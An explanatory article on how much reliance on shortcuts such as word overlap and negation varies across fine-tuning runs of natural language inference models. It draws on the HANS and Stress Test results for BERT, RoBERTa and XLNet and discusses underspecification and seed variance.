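# How far shortcut reliance varies between fine-tuning runs of language inference models

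## Language inference, shortcuts and the sources of randomness in fine-tuning

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. From 2018 onwards, a common way to build such a model was to take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on labelled sentence pairs, which is called fine-tuning.

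When the same model is fine-tuned several times with only the random choices in training changed, its scores on an ordinary test are nearly the same. On tests that detect shortcut use, the scores can differ by tens of percentage points. This is a problem when comparing two models trained once each, and researchers often work from a single run. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) cites a survey of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used one fixed random seed.

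### The task and its training data

Three sentence pairs from the most widely used training set illustrate the labels. "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". Someone who says they live in Carrollton may or may not own a house there, so "I have a house in Carrollton" is neutral.

The training set is the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, or MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They showed paid workers a sentence from an existing text and asked for three new ones: one that was definitely correct given the original, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. This produced 392,702 training pairs from five genres: fiction, government documents, magazine articles, telephone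 conversations and travel guides. The development set has another 20,000 pairs, half from the same five genres (the "matched" half) and half from five genres that are not in the training data. A model's score on the matched half is its in-distribution accuracy, meaning its accuracy on new examples produced in the same way as the training data.

Workers who write hundreds of sentences fall into habits, such as negating the original sentence because that is the quickest way to write a false one. A model can learn this pattern. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis. It still labelled 53.9% of the matched MNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. Words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" were strongly associated with contradiction,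 although none of the five words with the strongest association appeared in more than 7.6% of MNLI's contradiction hypotheses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) later found the same habit in the inference data it examined, where every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labelled a contradiction.

A rule like "negation means contradiction" is a heuristic: a shortcut that is often right on the training data without being the task itself.

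### How fine-tuning works

Most of the evidence on run-to-run variation concerns BERT, a Google language model introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Google first pretrained it on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Pretraining hides 15% of the word pieces in a passage and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts them well. It also trains the model to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The resulting checkpoint, or saved set of weights, contains 110 million weights in BERT-base and 340 million in BERT-large.

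To turn a checkpoint into an NLI model, the programmer feeds in premise and hypothesis as one sequence with a special marker in front. BERT-base converts that marker into a list of 768 numbers, c, which comes to stand for the whole pair. A new layer, the classifier, multiplies c by a table of weights W with three rows, one for each label, and converts the three results into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wc)

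The classifier has only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, and they start out random. Training then adjusts both these and the pretrained weights to raise the probability of the correct label. Devlin and colleagues made 3 passes over the data in batches of 32 pairs, which comes to about 36,800 small adjustments on MNLI.

BERT stopped being a good guide to what AI can do long before late 2026, but it is still useful here because fine-tuning it is quick. Any fine-tuning result in the BERT paper can be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's machine-learning processors, so a laboratory can do a hundred runs and compare them.

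### What the two kinds of seed change

Computers draw random numbers from a generator that starts from a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. The fine-tuning seed determines the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. It usually also determines dropout, a standard precaution that switches off a randomly chosen fraction of the network's internal signals (a tenth, in BERT) during training. Runs that differ only in seed use the same checkpoint, training pairs, test set, learning rate and number of passes through the training data.

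Papers differ slightly on what varies between runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, say that their runs differed only in the classifier's initial weights and the example order, and do not mention dropout. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treat initial weights, order and dropout as separate sources of randomness. They varied each one over 200 seeds while holding the others fixed, then did 200 more runs with every seed fixed to measure the remaining numerical noise.

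It may seem odd that so small a random part could matter. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, tested this on BERT-large with a two-label classifier, whose 2,048 weights make up 0.0006% of the model. They crossed 25 classifier initialisations with 25 data orders, 625 runs in all, on a small inference task called RTE with about 2,500 training pairs. Their yardstick was the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a run from the average run. For k runs with accuracies a₁ to aₖ and average ā, it is

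s = √[ (1/k) · Σ (aᵢ − ā)² ]

Five runs scoring 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% average 30%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. (Dividing by k − 1 instead of k, as statisticians often do when estimating from a few runs, gives about 16.) On RTE, the standard deviation over all runs was 6.9 points. It averaged 6.6 among runs that shared an initialisation and 6.7 among runs that shared a data order, so fixing only the initialisation or only the data order barely reduces the spread.

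Part of that spread came from failed runs that did little better than always guessing the most common label. Such failures show up in ordinary accuracy. So does the variation that Zhou and colleagues found more recently when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT, with five seeds per task. The standard deviation (which they label "variance") ranged from 0.07 points on a large question-matching task to 18.22 on one version of RTE. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), comparisons across several seeds are rare for large language models because each fine-tuning run costs so much.

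The pretraining seed acts earlier and on far more of the model. It sets the initial value of every weight and the order of the pretraining text, and so determines the resulting checkpoint. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) produced 25 BERT-base checkpoints that differ only in pretraining seed, using about 1,728 TPU-hours for each. Most researchers download the one checkpoint that the developer released and never vary the pretraining seed. Sellam and colleagues point out that results from one checkpoint describe only that checkpoint, and that conclusions about the procedure that made it, including the choice of model size, require several.

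### HANS, a test for word-overlap shortcuts

A challenge set is a test built so that a model using a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. The one that matters most here is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets three heuristics:

| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that is… | Right | Wrong | MNLI training pairs for / against |
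|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of its words, in any order | The judge was paid by the actor → The actor paid the judge | The actor was paid by the judge → The actor paid the judge | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of it | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept | 1,004 / 58 |

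The three rules are nested because every grammatical unit in these examples is also an unbroken stretch of the premise, and every unbroken stretch is made of the premise's words. Each row's count therefore includes the counts below it. In the test itself, McCoy and colleagues kept the groups separate, so that, for example, no lexical-overlap example also falls under one of the narrower rules.

They wrote ten sentence templates for each of the three heuristics, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000, and chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible so that a model could not succeed merely by rejecting absurd hypotheses.

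HANS has two labels where MNLI has three, because McCoy and colleagues counted both neutral and contradiction as "non-entailment". This avoided having to choose between them when the right label is unclear. For example, the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" does not rule out that the actor helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but a reader would normally assume the help went one way, which suggests contradiction.

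A model that always follows the lexical-overlap heuristic answers "entailment" on all 30,000 HANS examples, because every HANS hypothesis consists of words from its premise. It scores 100% on the 15,000 examples where entailment is correct and 0% on the 15,000 where it is not. Its overall score is 50%, the same as for tossing a coin, so the two halves need to be reported separately. Runs can differ most visibly on the second half, the heuristic-inconsistent examples.

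A high score on the heuristic-inconsistent half does not prove understanding either, since a model that never answers "entailment" would get 100% on that half and 0% on the other. Merging the labels also slightly favors non-entailment answers, because a model guessing evenly among three labels would be right on two thirds of the non-entailment examples.

The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019, including BERT, were almost always right on the entailment examples but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailment ones. Crowd workers did about equally well on both, scoring 75% on the entailment examples they judged and 77% on the non-entailment ones. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

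### The Stress Test and its appended phrases

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues built the NLI Stress Test from MNLI examples in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). Its word-overlap part adds "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in the development set, and its negation part adds "and false is not true". In the negation part, for example, "The country's history has been turbulent" becomes "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". Both added phrases are always true, so the correct label doesn't change.

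Each phrase targets a different shortcut. "And true is true" adds words that the premise lacks, so a model that treats low overlap as a sign against entailment will shift towards "neutral". HANS tests the reverse case, where overlap is complete and models that rely on it tend to answer "entailment" too often. "And false is not true" contains "not", so it should push a model that links negation with contradiction towards answering "contradiction".

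The negation part is the less clear test of the two. Naik and colleagues tested models from before BERT, and accuracy on this part fell by about 23 points on average among the four strongest. However, the models wrongly answered "neutral" more often, not "contradiction". The extra words seem to have hurt accuracy by lowering the overlap, regardless of any effect of the "not". *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) gives another reason for caution. A model with hand-made features for overlap and negation, which should have been especially vulnerable, lost little accuracy on these tests. A low score on the negation part therefore shows that the added phrase disturbs a model, but is weaker evidence that the model relies on negation.

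### Why the data leave room for luck

The MNLI counts in the table suggest how two runs could learn different rules without anyone noticing. Only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs (about 0.07%) contradict the lexical-overlap heuristic. If the proportion is the same in the matched development set, six or seven of its 9,815 examples contradict it, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of in-distribution accuracy. A different shortcut can also explain about half of the 261, because they have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis.

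*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this situation its name in machine learning. Underspecification means that the training data and in-distribution accuracy do not determine which of several different rules a model learns. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because 3 and 7 solve it and so do 5 and 5.

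D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a structural conflict, where the training data favor the shortcut and a model with the right rule would score worse. In a structural conflict, identically trained models should all show the same defect. Under underspecification they should differ, and the study found such differences between runs in several fields, including language. An experiment with HANS fits the view that MNLI is underspecified. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the model could learn a better rule with little change in ordinary accuracy.

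Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. For example, a run can score 1 on a test example if it gives the right label and 0 if not. If half of all runs get example A right and the same half get example B right, the covariance between A and B is 0.25. If half get each example right but success on one has no bearing on success on the other, the covariance is zero. Covariance matters for challenge sets because a run that has picked up a shortcut may fail on thousands of similar examples at once. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, use covariance to explain why scores on HANS and parts of the Stress Test are so unstable.

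Suppose, then, that a researcher fine-tunes BERT-base once and BERT-large once, and the larger model scores higher on the heuristic-inconsistent half of HANS. The gap has two parts:

observed gap = (average for large − average for base) + (luck of the large run − luck of the base run)

If two models of different size are each fine-tuned once, the difference between their results may be partly luck, and there is no way to tell how much. Only the difference between their average results, taken over all the runs the researcher might have done, is evidence about the effect of size. Even that difference includes luck in the two starting checkpoints, which repeating the fine-tuning does not remove.

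## One hundred fine-tuning runs of the same BERT model

To measure how much chance affects a fine-tuning run, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same BERT-base checkpoint on MNLI 100 times. They used the "uncased" version, which ignores capitalization. Each run made three passes over the training data, and only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples differed between runs. They tested all 100 models on the matched MNLI development set and on HANS. They first circulated the results in 2019 and published them at a workshop in November 2020.

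### Nearly identical results on MNLI

In-distribution accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, so the best run classified about 120 more of the 9,815 examples correctly than the worst. None of the 100 runs collapsed the way some of Dodge and colleagues' runs did on the small RTE task, so failed training can't explain the HANS results.

The runs also made mostly the same mistakes. On average, two runs agreed on 93.1% of the examples. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 examples (66%) and all 100 were wrong on 526 (5%). If the runs had made their errors independently, almost no example would have been right in all 100.

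That leaves 2,763 examples, or 28%, which some runs got right and others got wrong. Two typical runs disagree on almost 700 examples, but their accuracies differ by only a fraction of a point because each run gets about the same number of examples right that the other gets wrong. So the runs vary somewhat on MNLI too, but the differences mostly cancel out in the accuracy score.

### Large differences on one part of HANS

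HANS has six groups of 5,000 examples, one for each combination of heuristic and correct label. These are the accuracies over the 100 runs, in percent:

| Examples | Correct label | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | any of the three | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | under 0.5 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | entailment | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| HANS, subsequence | entailment | 98 | 100 | 99 | under 0.5 |
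| HANS, constituent | entailment | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | non-entailment | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| HANS, subsequence | non-entailment | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| HANS, constituent | non-entailment | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

The heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap examples stand out, with a 50-point gap between the lowest and highest runs. Two laboratories that each fine-tuned this checkpoint once on the same training data could report 5% and 55% without either having made a mistake.

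Every run got at least 93% of the matching entailment examples right, so the higher-scoring runs did not improve just by answering "non-entailment" more often. The best run wrongly answered "entailment" on 45% of the non-entailment pairs, so it could partly tell the two kinds of pairs apart. The worst run did so on 95% of them, which is close to what the pure lexical-overlap heuristic would produce.

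The overall HANS score shows little of this variation because the group makes up a sixth of the test. A 50-point difference within the group changes the overall score by only about 8 points.

### The five lexical-overlap templates

This table splits the most variable group by sentence template. The last column gives results for the single BERT run that McCoy and colleagues reported when they introduced HANS in 2019. All figures are accuracies in percent.

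| Template | Example (the premise does not entail the hypothesis) | Range over 100 runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Single run in the HANS paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0–66 | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4–76 | 41 | 18 | 25 |
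| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9–67 | 33 | 14 | 18 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12–72 | 45 | 15 | 39 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0–4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The subject-object swap row is perhaps the most surprising. A model needs to do little more than tell the subject from the object to get these cases right, yet some runs got all of them wrong and another got about two thirds right.

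No run came close to mastering the task. The highest score on any template was 76%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin and 67% for guessing evenly among the three MNLI labels. The runs therefore ranged from near-total to partial reliance on the heuristic.

A run that does well on one template also tends to do well on the others. The arithmetic shows this even without the individual results. If scores on the five templates were unrelated, the standard deviation for the whole group would be

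√(17² + 18² + 14² + 15² + 1²) / 5 ≈ 6 points

If scores on the five templates rose and fell together perfectly across runs, the standard deviation of the overall score would be 13 points, the average of the five templates' standard deviations. It is actually 12. The five template minimums also average 5%, which is what the worst single run scored on the group as a whole, so that run must have been at or near the bottom on every template. The variation between runs therefore seems to be fairly general, rather than a matter of chance on each template separately.

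The single run from the HANS paper averages 16% over the five templates, about one standard deviation below the mean of the 100 later runs. McCoy and colleagues contrasted BERT's 39% on conjunctions with its 0% on subject-object swaps. The 100 runs differ in the same direction, averaging 45% on conjunctions and 19% on swaps. But the 0% is not a general property of BERT-base, because scores on swaps ranged from 0% to 66% across those runs. The later runs still clearly support the broader conclusion that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI does badly where the heuristics fail.

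### Consistent failure is not robustness

The passive template has the smallest spread of the five, with a standard deviation of 1 point, because nearly every run got nearly every example wrong. The small spread is therefore not evidence that the model is robust on passives.

Scores near 0% cannot vary much, because accuracy has a floor. If the average over all runs is m percent, the standard deviation can be at most

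√[m(100 − m)]

which is about 10 points for an average of 1%, and 45 points for an average of 28%. The same limit applies near 100%. So a standard deviation means little without the average next to it.

High, stable scores can also be misleading. The runs labeled 96% to 99% of the HANS entailment examples correctly, with little variation, but a model could do this by relying only on the heuristic. Robustness against a heuristic would require high scores on both the entailment and non-entailment examples in every run, and BERT-base did not achieve this for any of the three heuristics.

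Every run also fails on most of the subsequence examples. McCoy and colleagues found that no run exceeded 5% accuracy on premises like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" with the hypothesis that the managers heard the secretary. But when a phrase follows the subject, as in "The managers near the scientist shouted", accuracy on the false conclusion that the scientist shouted ranged from 0% to 35%. Among the constituent examples, accuracy ranged from 14% to 70% for clauses introduced by a word like "unless", but only from 0% to 3% for sentences joined by "or". The constituent group's standard deviation is a modest 4 points because its accuracy is an average over templates that vary a lot and templates on which every run fails.

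Word order may explain why passives behave so differently from the other four lexical-overlap templates. Deleting "were" and "by" from "The senators were helped by the managers" gives the false hypothesis, "The senators helped the managers", without reordering any words. In the other four examples, the hypothesis puts some words in a new order. A run that had become somewhat sensitive to word order, but not to grammar, would improve on those four and still fail on passives. This would also fit the low scores on subsequence examples, where the order never changes. The 100 runs don't prove this explanation, because the templates weren't designed to separate word order from grammar.

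### Earlier results on artificial tasks

McCoy and colleagues cite three experiments from 2018 that had already found large differences between runs. All three used small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, and trained them from scratch on artificial tasks.

Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, had networks rewrite strings of symbols. Each of 40 input symbols has its own set of permitted output symbols, and the network has to replace every input symbol with a short group from the right set. The training strings were 5 to 10 symbols long and never repeated a symbol. Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their seed and tested each on four sets of 2,000 strings:

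| Test strings | Lowest run (%) | Highest run (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 99.73 | 99.88 | 99.85 | 0.03 |
| With repeated symbols | 45.70 | 99.85 | 86.67 | 13.39 |
| 1 to 4 symbols long | 32.80 | 96.35 | 64.36 | 18.61 |
| 11 to 15 symbols long | 0.15 | 97.60 | 32.09 | 20.63 |

The network with the best score on long strings had the worst score on repeated symbols. Across the 50 runs, the two scores had a correlation of −0.71. Different seeds led to different unintended rules, so these networks cannot be ranked from good to bad. On HANS's lexical-overlap templates, by contrast, runs tend to be better or worse on most templates at once.

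In *Memorize or generalize?* (Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, 2018), networks had to combine rules they had seen separately. The rules were eight arbitrary lookup tables, each turning every three-bit string into another. If table g turns 000 into 010 and table c turns 010 into 101, applying g and then c to 000 should give 101. The networks trained on all 64 pairs of tables, but Liška and colleagues held out two inputs per pair for testing. They trained 50,000 networks (the 100-run paper gives the number as 5,000, which is the size of a follow-up experiment). The average network got 19.6% of the test items right, but about 2% of networks got more than 80% right.

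Liška and colleagues then retrained 1,000 times from one of the most successful sets of initial weights and 1,000 times from one of the least successful. The initial weights had no visible effect on the chance of success, so the differences between runs probably came from the order of the training tasks.

The closest precedent is *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018), in which networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?" A network could do this by moving either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary to the front. In "My walrus that will eat can giggle", the main verb's auxiliary is "can", which is the correct one to move, but the first auxiliary is "will". The training data contained no questions made from sentences like this, so both rules fitted it.

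The experiment used 100 networks for each combination of six network designs and two small fragments of English, or 1,200 in total. One design usually moved the main verb's auxiliary, and another almost always moved the first auxiliary. For several designs, the choice of auxiliary depended heavily on the initial weights. Most networks of one such design scored poorly, but one was almost perfect, so a researcher who trained only that network would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the design.

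In all three experiments, the researchers deliberately left out the examples that would have shown which rule was correct. Nobody designed MNLI to be ambiguous, and it contains 261 training pairs that contradict the lexical-overlap heuristic. BERT also starts from weights that already encode much about English, whereas the small networks were trained from scratch. The 100 runs did not all learn the same rule from this checkpoint and training set, even though either difference might have been enough to make them do so.

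### A conjecture about many equally good solutions

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct labels low probability. If each possible setting of the weights is a point in a landscape and the loss is its height, a local minimum is the bottom of a valley, where any small change to the weights increases the loss.

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that this landscape has many local minima that BERT is equally likely to reach, and that models in different minima follow different rules. If so, which minimum a run reaches is essentially arbitrary and can depend on small things like the order of the examples. To reduce the variation, they suggest using models with stronger inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some kinds of rule, or training on data that cover more grammatical constructions, so that fewer minima correspond to rules that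 ignore those constructions. They also point out that children arrive at similar grammars despite hearing very different sentences.

The experiment did not test the conjecture, because it measured the models' answers and not the shape of the loss landscape. However, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) later found that MNLI models form clusters in that landscape that correspond to their lexical-overlap behavior.

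### One checkpoint, one size, one templated test

The classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples changed together across the 100 runs, so their effects can't be separated. All the runs also started from the same checkpoint, so the average of 28% and the standard deviation of 12 points may not hold for other checkpoints. McCoy and colleagues expected still more variation if pretraining were repeated too. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) attributes 89.9% of the variance in its grid of runs to the pretraining seed, although its seven seeds were chosen to differ.

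The fine-tuning recipe may matter as well. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI with three seeds, five passes over the data and much larger batches of 1,024 pairs. The models averaged 84.6% accuracy on MNLI with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so it was as stable as before. On the heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap examples, they averaged only 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Three runs are too few to estimate an average well when the spread is this large, but the result suggests that 28% may not be the normal score for BERT-base under every recipe.

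The experiment used only one model size, so it provides no evidence about whether larger models rely less on the heuristic or vary less between runs. But a difference of 20 or 30 points on these examples can arise between runs of the same model.

Other pretrained models can do much better than BERT-base. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa-base averaged 74.5% on HANS as a whole, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Results for a single group could vary much more. If all the variation came from one of the six groups, that group's standard deviation would be almost 9 points.

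The 5,000 heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap examples in HANS consist of five constructions, each repeated 1,000 times with different nouns and verbs, so they are closer to five separate questions than to 5,000. The gap between a run that scores 5% and one that scores 55% shows that the two runs follow different rules. But because such pairs are rare in MNLI, the gap doesn't show how often either run would go wrong on ordinary text.

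Recent evidence suggests that the general pattern is not limited to BERT or to templated sentences. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recognition model built around a language model, with six seeds. On held-out recordings from the same collection as the training data, the six runs' word error rates (transcription mistakes relative to the number of words spoken) were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection of real recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

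Ginjala and colleagues gave the trainable weights the same starting values in every run, so unlike in the BERT experiment, random initial weights could not have caused the differences. They repeated the comparison with three seeds on an 8-billion-weight version of the model and found a spread of 0.06 points on the familiar recordings and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

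## Repeated runs across models, including negation and word-overlap tests

The 100-run experiment used a single model and a single challenge set. In a 2020 study of performance instability, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with ten seeds each and scored all 80 runs on 15 test sets.

Six of the models are BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet in their base and large sizes. RoBERTa, from 2019, has the same structure as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text. XLNet, also from 2019, was trained to predict words one at a time in varying orders instead of filling in hidden words. The other two models are versions of ESIM, a recurrent network from 2017, with and without pretrained word representations called ELMo.

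The training data combined MNLI with the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), an older collection of the same kind. This table gives each pretrained model's average accuracy over ten runs, in percent, with the standard deviation in points in parentheses:

| Model | MNLI, matched | HANS, overall | Stress Test, negation | Stress Test, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.7 (0.24) | 62.3 (1.51) | 55.4 (0.65) | 59.6 (0.90) |
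| BERT-large | 86.6 (0.17) | 72.4 (1.78) | 62.3 (1.55) | 64.5 (1.71) |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.6 (0.12) | 72.5 (1.02) | 57.4 (0.63) | 63.4 (0.98) |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 (0.17) | 75.9 (0.99) | 60.0 (2.04) | 63.1 (1.71) |
| XLNet-base | 86.8 (0.28) | 66.3 (1.08) | 57.2 (0.56) | 63.7 (2.04) |
| XLNet-large | 89.5 (0.20) | 75.8 (1.22) | 60.5 (3.25) | 67.5 (2.37) |

### Larger models vary more on negation

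The spread on the negation part is greater for the large model in all three families, rising from 0.65 to 1.55 points for BERT, from 0.63 to 2.04 for RoBERTa and from 0.56 to 3.25 for XLNet.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but these increases are hard to attribute to chance. If two models had the same true spread and their scores were normally distributed, one estimate would be at least double the other only about 5% of the time. Here the large models' estimates are 2.4, 3.2 and 5.8 times those of the base models. The word-overlap spread also grows with model size, but only by factors of 1.2 to 1.9, so the evidence is weaker. The spread on HANS hardly changes.

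The large models also have higher averages on negation, but adding "and false is not true" lowers accuracy about as much in the large RoBERTa and XLNet models as in the base ones. Zhou and colleagues used the mismatched version of a Stress Test part where there was one, so the fair comparison is with accuracy on mismatched MNLI. Accuracy fell by 30.3 points for RoBERTa-base and 30.0 for RoBERTa-large, and by 29.2 points for XLNet-base and 28.9 for XLNet-large. Only BERT's drop was much smaller in the large model, at 24.5 points compared with 29.5 for the base model.

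Comparing one run of each model size could easily rank the sizes incorrectly. XLNet-large scores 3.3 points higher than XLNet-base on negation on average, but the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the smaller model would score higher about one time in six. For RoBERTa on word overlap, where the averages are almost equal, either size would be about equally likely to score higher.

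*Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) helps explain why "and true is true" lowers accuracy so much. When the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, BERT was right on 99.7% of entailment examples but only 13.3% of non-entailment examples. When the overlap was between 20% and 40%, its accuracy fell to 64.5% on entailment examples and rose to 95.1% on non-entailment examples. BERT therefore seems to become gradually more likely to predict entailment as overlap increases.

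### Stable and unstable test sets

Large variation is not a feature of every challenge set. The last column of this table gives the lowest and highest standard deviations among the six pretrained models, in points:

| Test set | What it contains | Examples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Ordinary held-out pairs | 9,842 | 0.07–0.14 |
| MNLI, mismatched | Ordinary pairs from other genres | 9,832 | 0.14–0.20 |
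| MNLI, matched | Ordinary held-out pairs | 9,815 | 0.12–0.28 |
| SICK | Pairs based on image and video captions | 9,841 | 0.22–0.34 |
| Stress Test, length | Sentences of very different lengths | 9,815 | 0.15–0.34 |
| SNLI-hard | SNLI pairs that the hypothesis alone does not give away | 3,261 | 0.30–0.40 |
| Stress Test, spelling | Spelling and grammar errors | 8,243 | 0.22–0.48 |
| Break NLI | Premises with a word swapped | 8,193 | 0.19–0.63 |
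| EQUATE, natural | Quantities in real-world text | 1,384 | 0.55–0.83 |
| HANS | Templated overlap examples | 30,000 | 0.99–1.78 |
| Stress Test, antonyms | Words replaced by their opposites | 1,561 | 0.89–2.14 |
| Stress Test, word overlap | "And true is true" added | 9,815 | 0.90–2.37 |
| Stress Test, negation | "And false is not true" added | 9,815 | 0.56–3.25 |
| EQUATE, synthetic | Constructed arithmetic and quantity problems | 8,318 | 2.71–4.33 |
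| Stress Test, numerical | Constructed quantity problems | 7,596 | 3.39–5.25 |

SNLI-hard is a challenge set that removes an easy cue but keeps the variety of ordinary SNLI, and its scores are stable. The most variable sets are mostly built by rule, and Zhou and colleagues link their variability to groups of similar examples that a run gets right or wrong together. The two sets at the bottom of the table aren't independent evidence, because EQUATE's synthetic part includes a Stress Test component and probably consists mostly of the same numerical examples.

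To compare test sets of different sizes, Zhou and colleagues calculated a normalized deviation. If s is the standard deviation on a test set and N is the number of examples, it is

(s on the test / s on matched MNLI) × √(N of the test / N of matched MNLI)

For RoBERTa-large on the numerical test, this gives (5.25 / 0.17) × √(7,596 / 9,815), or about 27, the highest value for any model and test set. This is a ratio of standard deviations, although the paper's introduction describes it as a ratio of variances.

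The formula uses a square root because chance variation averages out over more examples. If success on each example were independent of the others, a test four times as long would have half the standard deviation. As Zhou and colleagues note, the formula assumes this independence, which fails on the unstable sets. BERT-base's standard deviation on HANS is about 6 times its standard deviation on MNLI, and correcting for size raises this ratio to 11. But deleting two thirds of the examples from every HANS template would probably leave the run-to-run spread much the same, while the normalized figure would fall by about 40%.

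The normalized deviation also depends heavily on its small denominator, the standard deviation on MNLI. XLNet-base varies more than RoBERTa-base on the numerical test (a standard deviation of 4.31 points against 3.39), but its normalized deviation is only about half as large (13.3 against 25.8) because it also varies more on MNLI. The plain standard deviation is more useful for judging how far a single run might be from the average.

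### Averaging hides most of the variation on HANS

Zhou and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.51 points for BERT-base on HANS, with a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest runs. These figures seem hard to reconcile with the 100-run experiment by McCoy and colleagues, who found a standard deviation of 12 points and a gap of 50 points in one group, the heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap examples.

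Most of the discrepancy is arithmetic. Because that group is only a sixth of HANS, its 12 points add just 2 points to the overall figure. If all six groups varied independently, the overall standard deviation would be

√(12² + 4² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 0²) / 6 ≈ 2.1 points

The remaining difference between 2.1 and 1.51 could be chance, since the 1.51 comes from ten runs. The training data also differed. With SNLI added, BERT-base averaged 62.3% on HANS, while the mean of the six group averages in the 100-run experiment is about 57%.

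An overall HANS score is therefore a poor measure of how much the runs differ. BERT-large's overall variation of 1.78 points could include variation of almost 11 points in a single group, but Zhou and colleagues give only overall scores, so there is no way to check.

The average can also make very different models look alike. BERT-large and RoBERTa-base both score about 72%, but they may fail on different constructions. ESIM scores 49.9% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, as expected if every run almost always answered "entailment".

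### Swings during training

Zhou and colleagues also tested snapshots of the models saved every 500 training steps, or 117 per run. BERT's accuracy changed smoothly on MNLI and SNLI but went up and down on HANS and the numerical test. On the numerical test, two neighboring snapshots of the same run could have very different scores. The result therefore depends partly on when training stops.

They then measured how well accuracy on one test set tracks accuracy on another as training proceeds. For each run, they ranked the snapshots by accuracy on each set and calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. They averaged the correlations over seeds.

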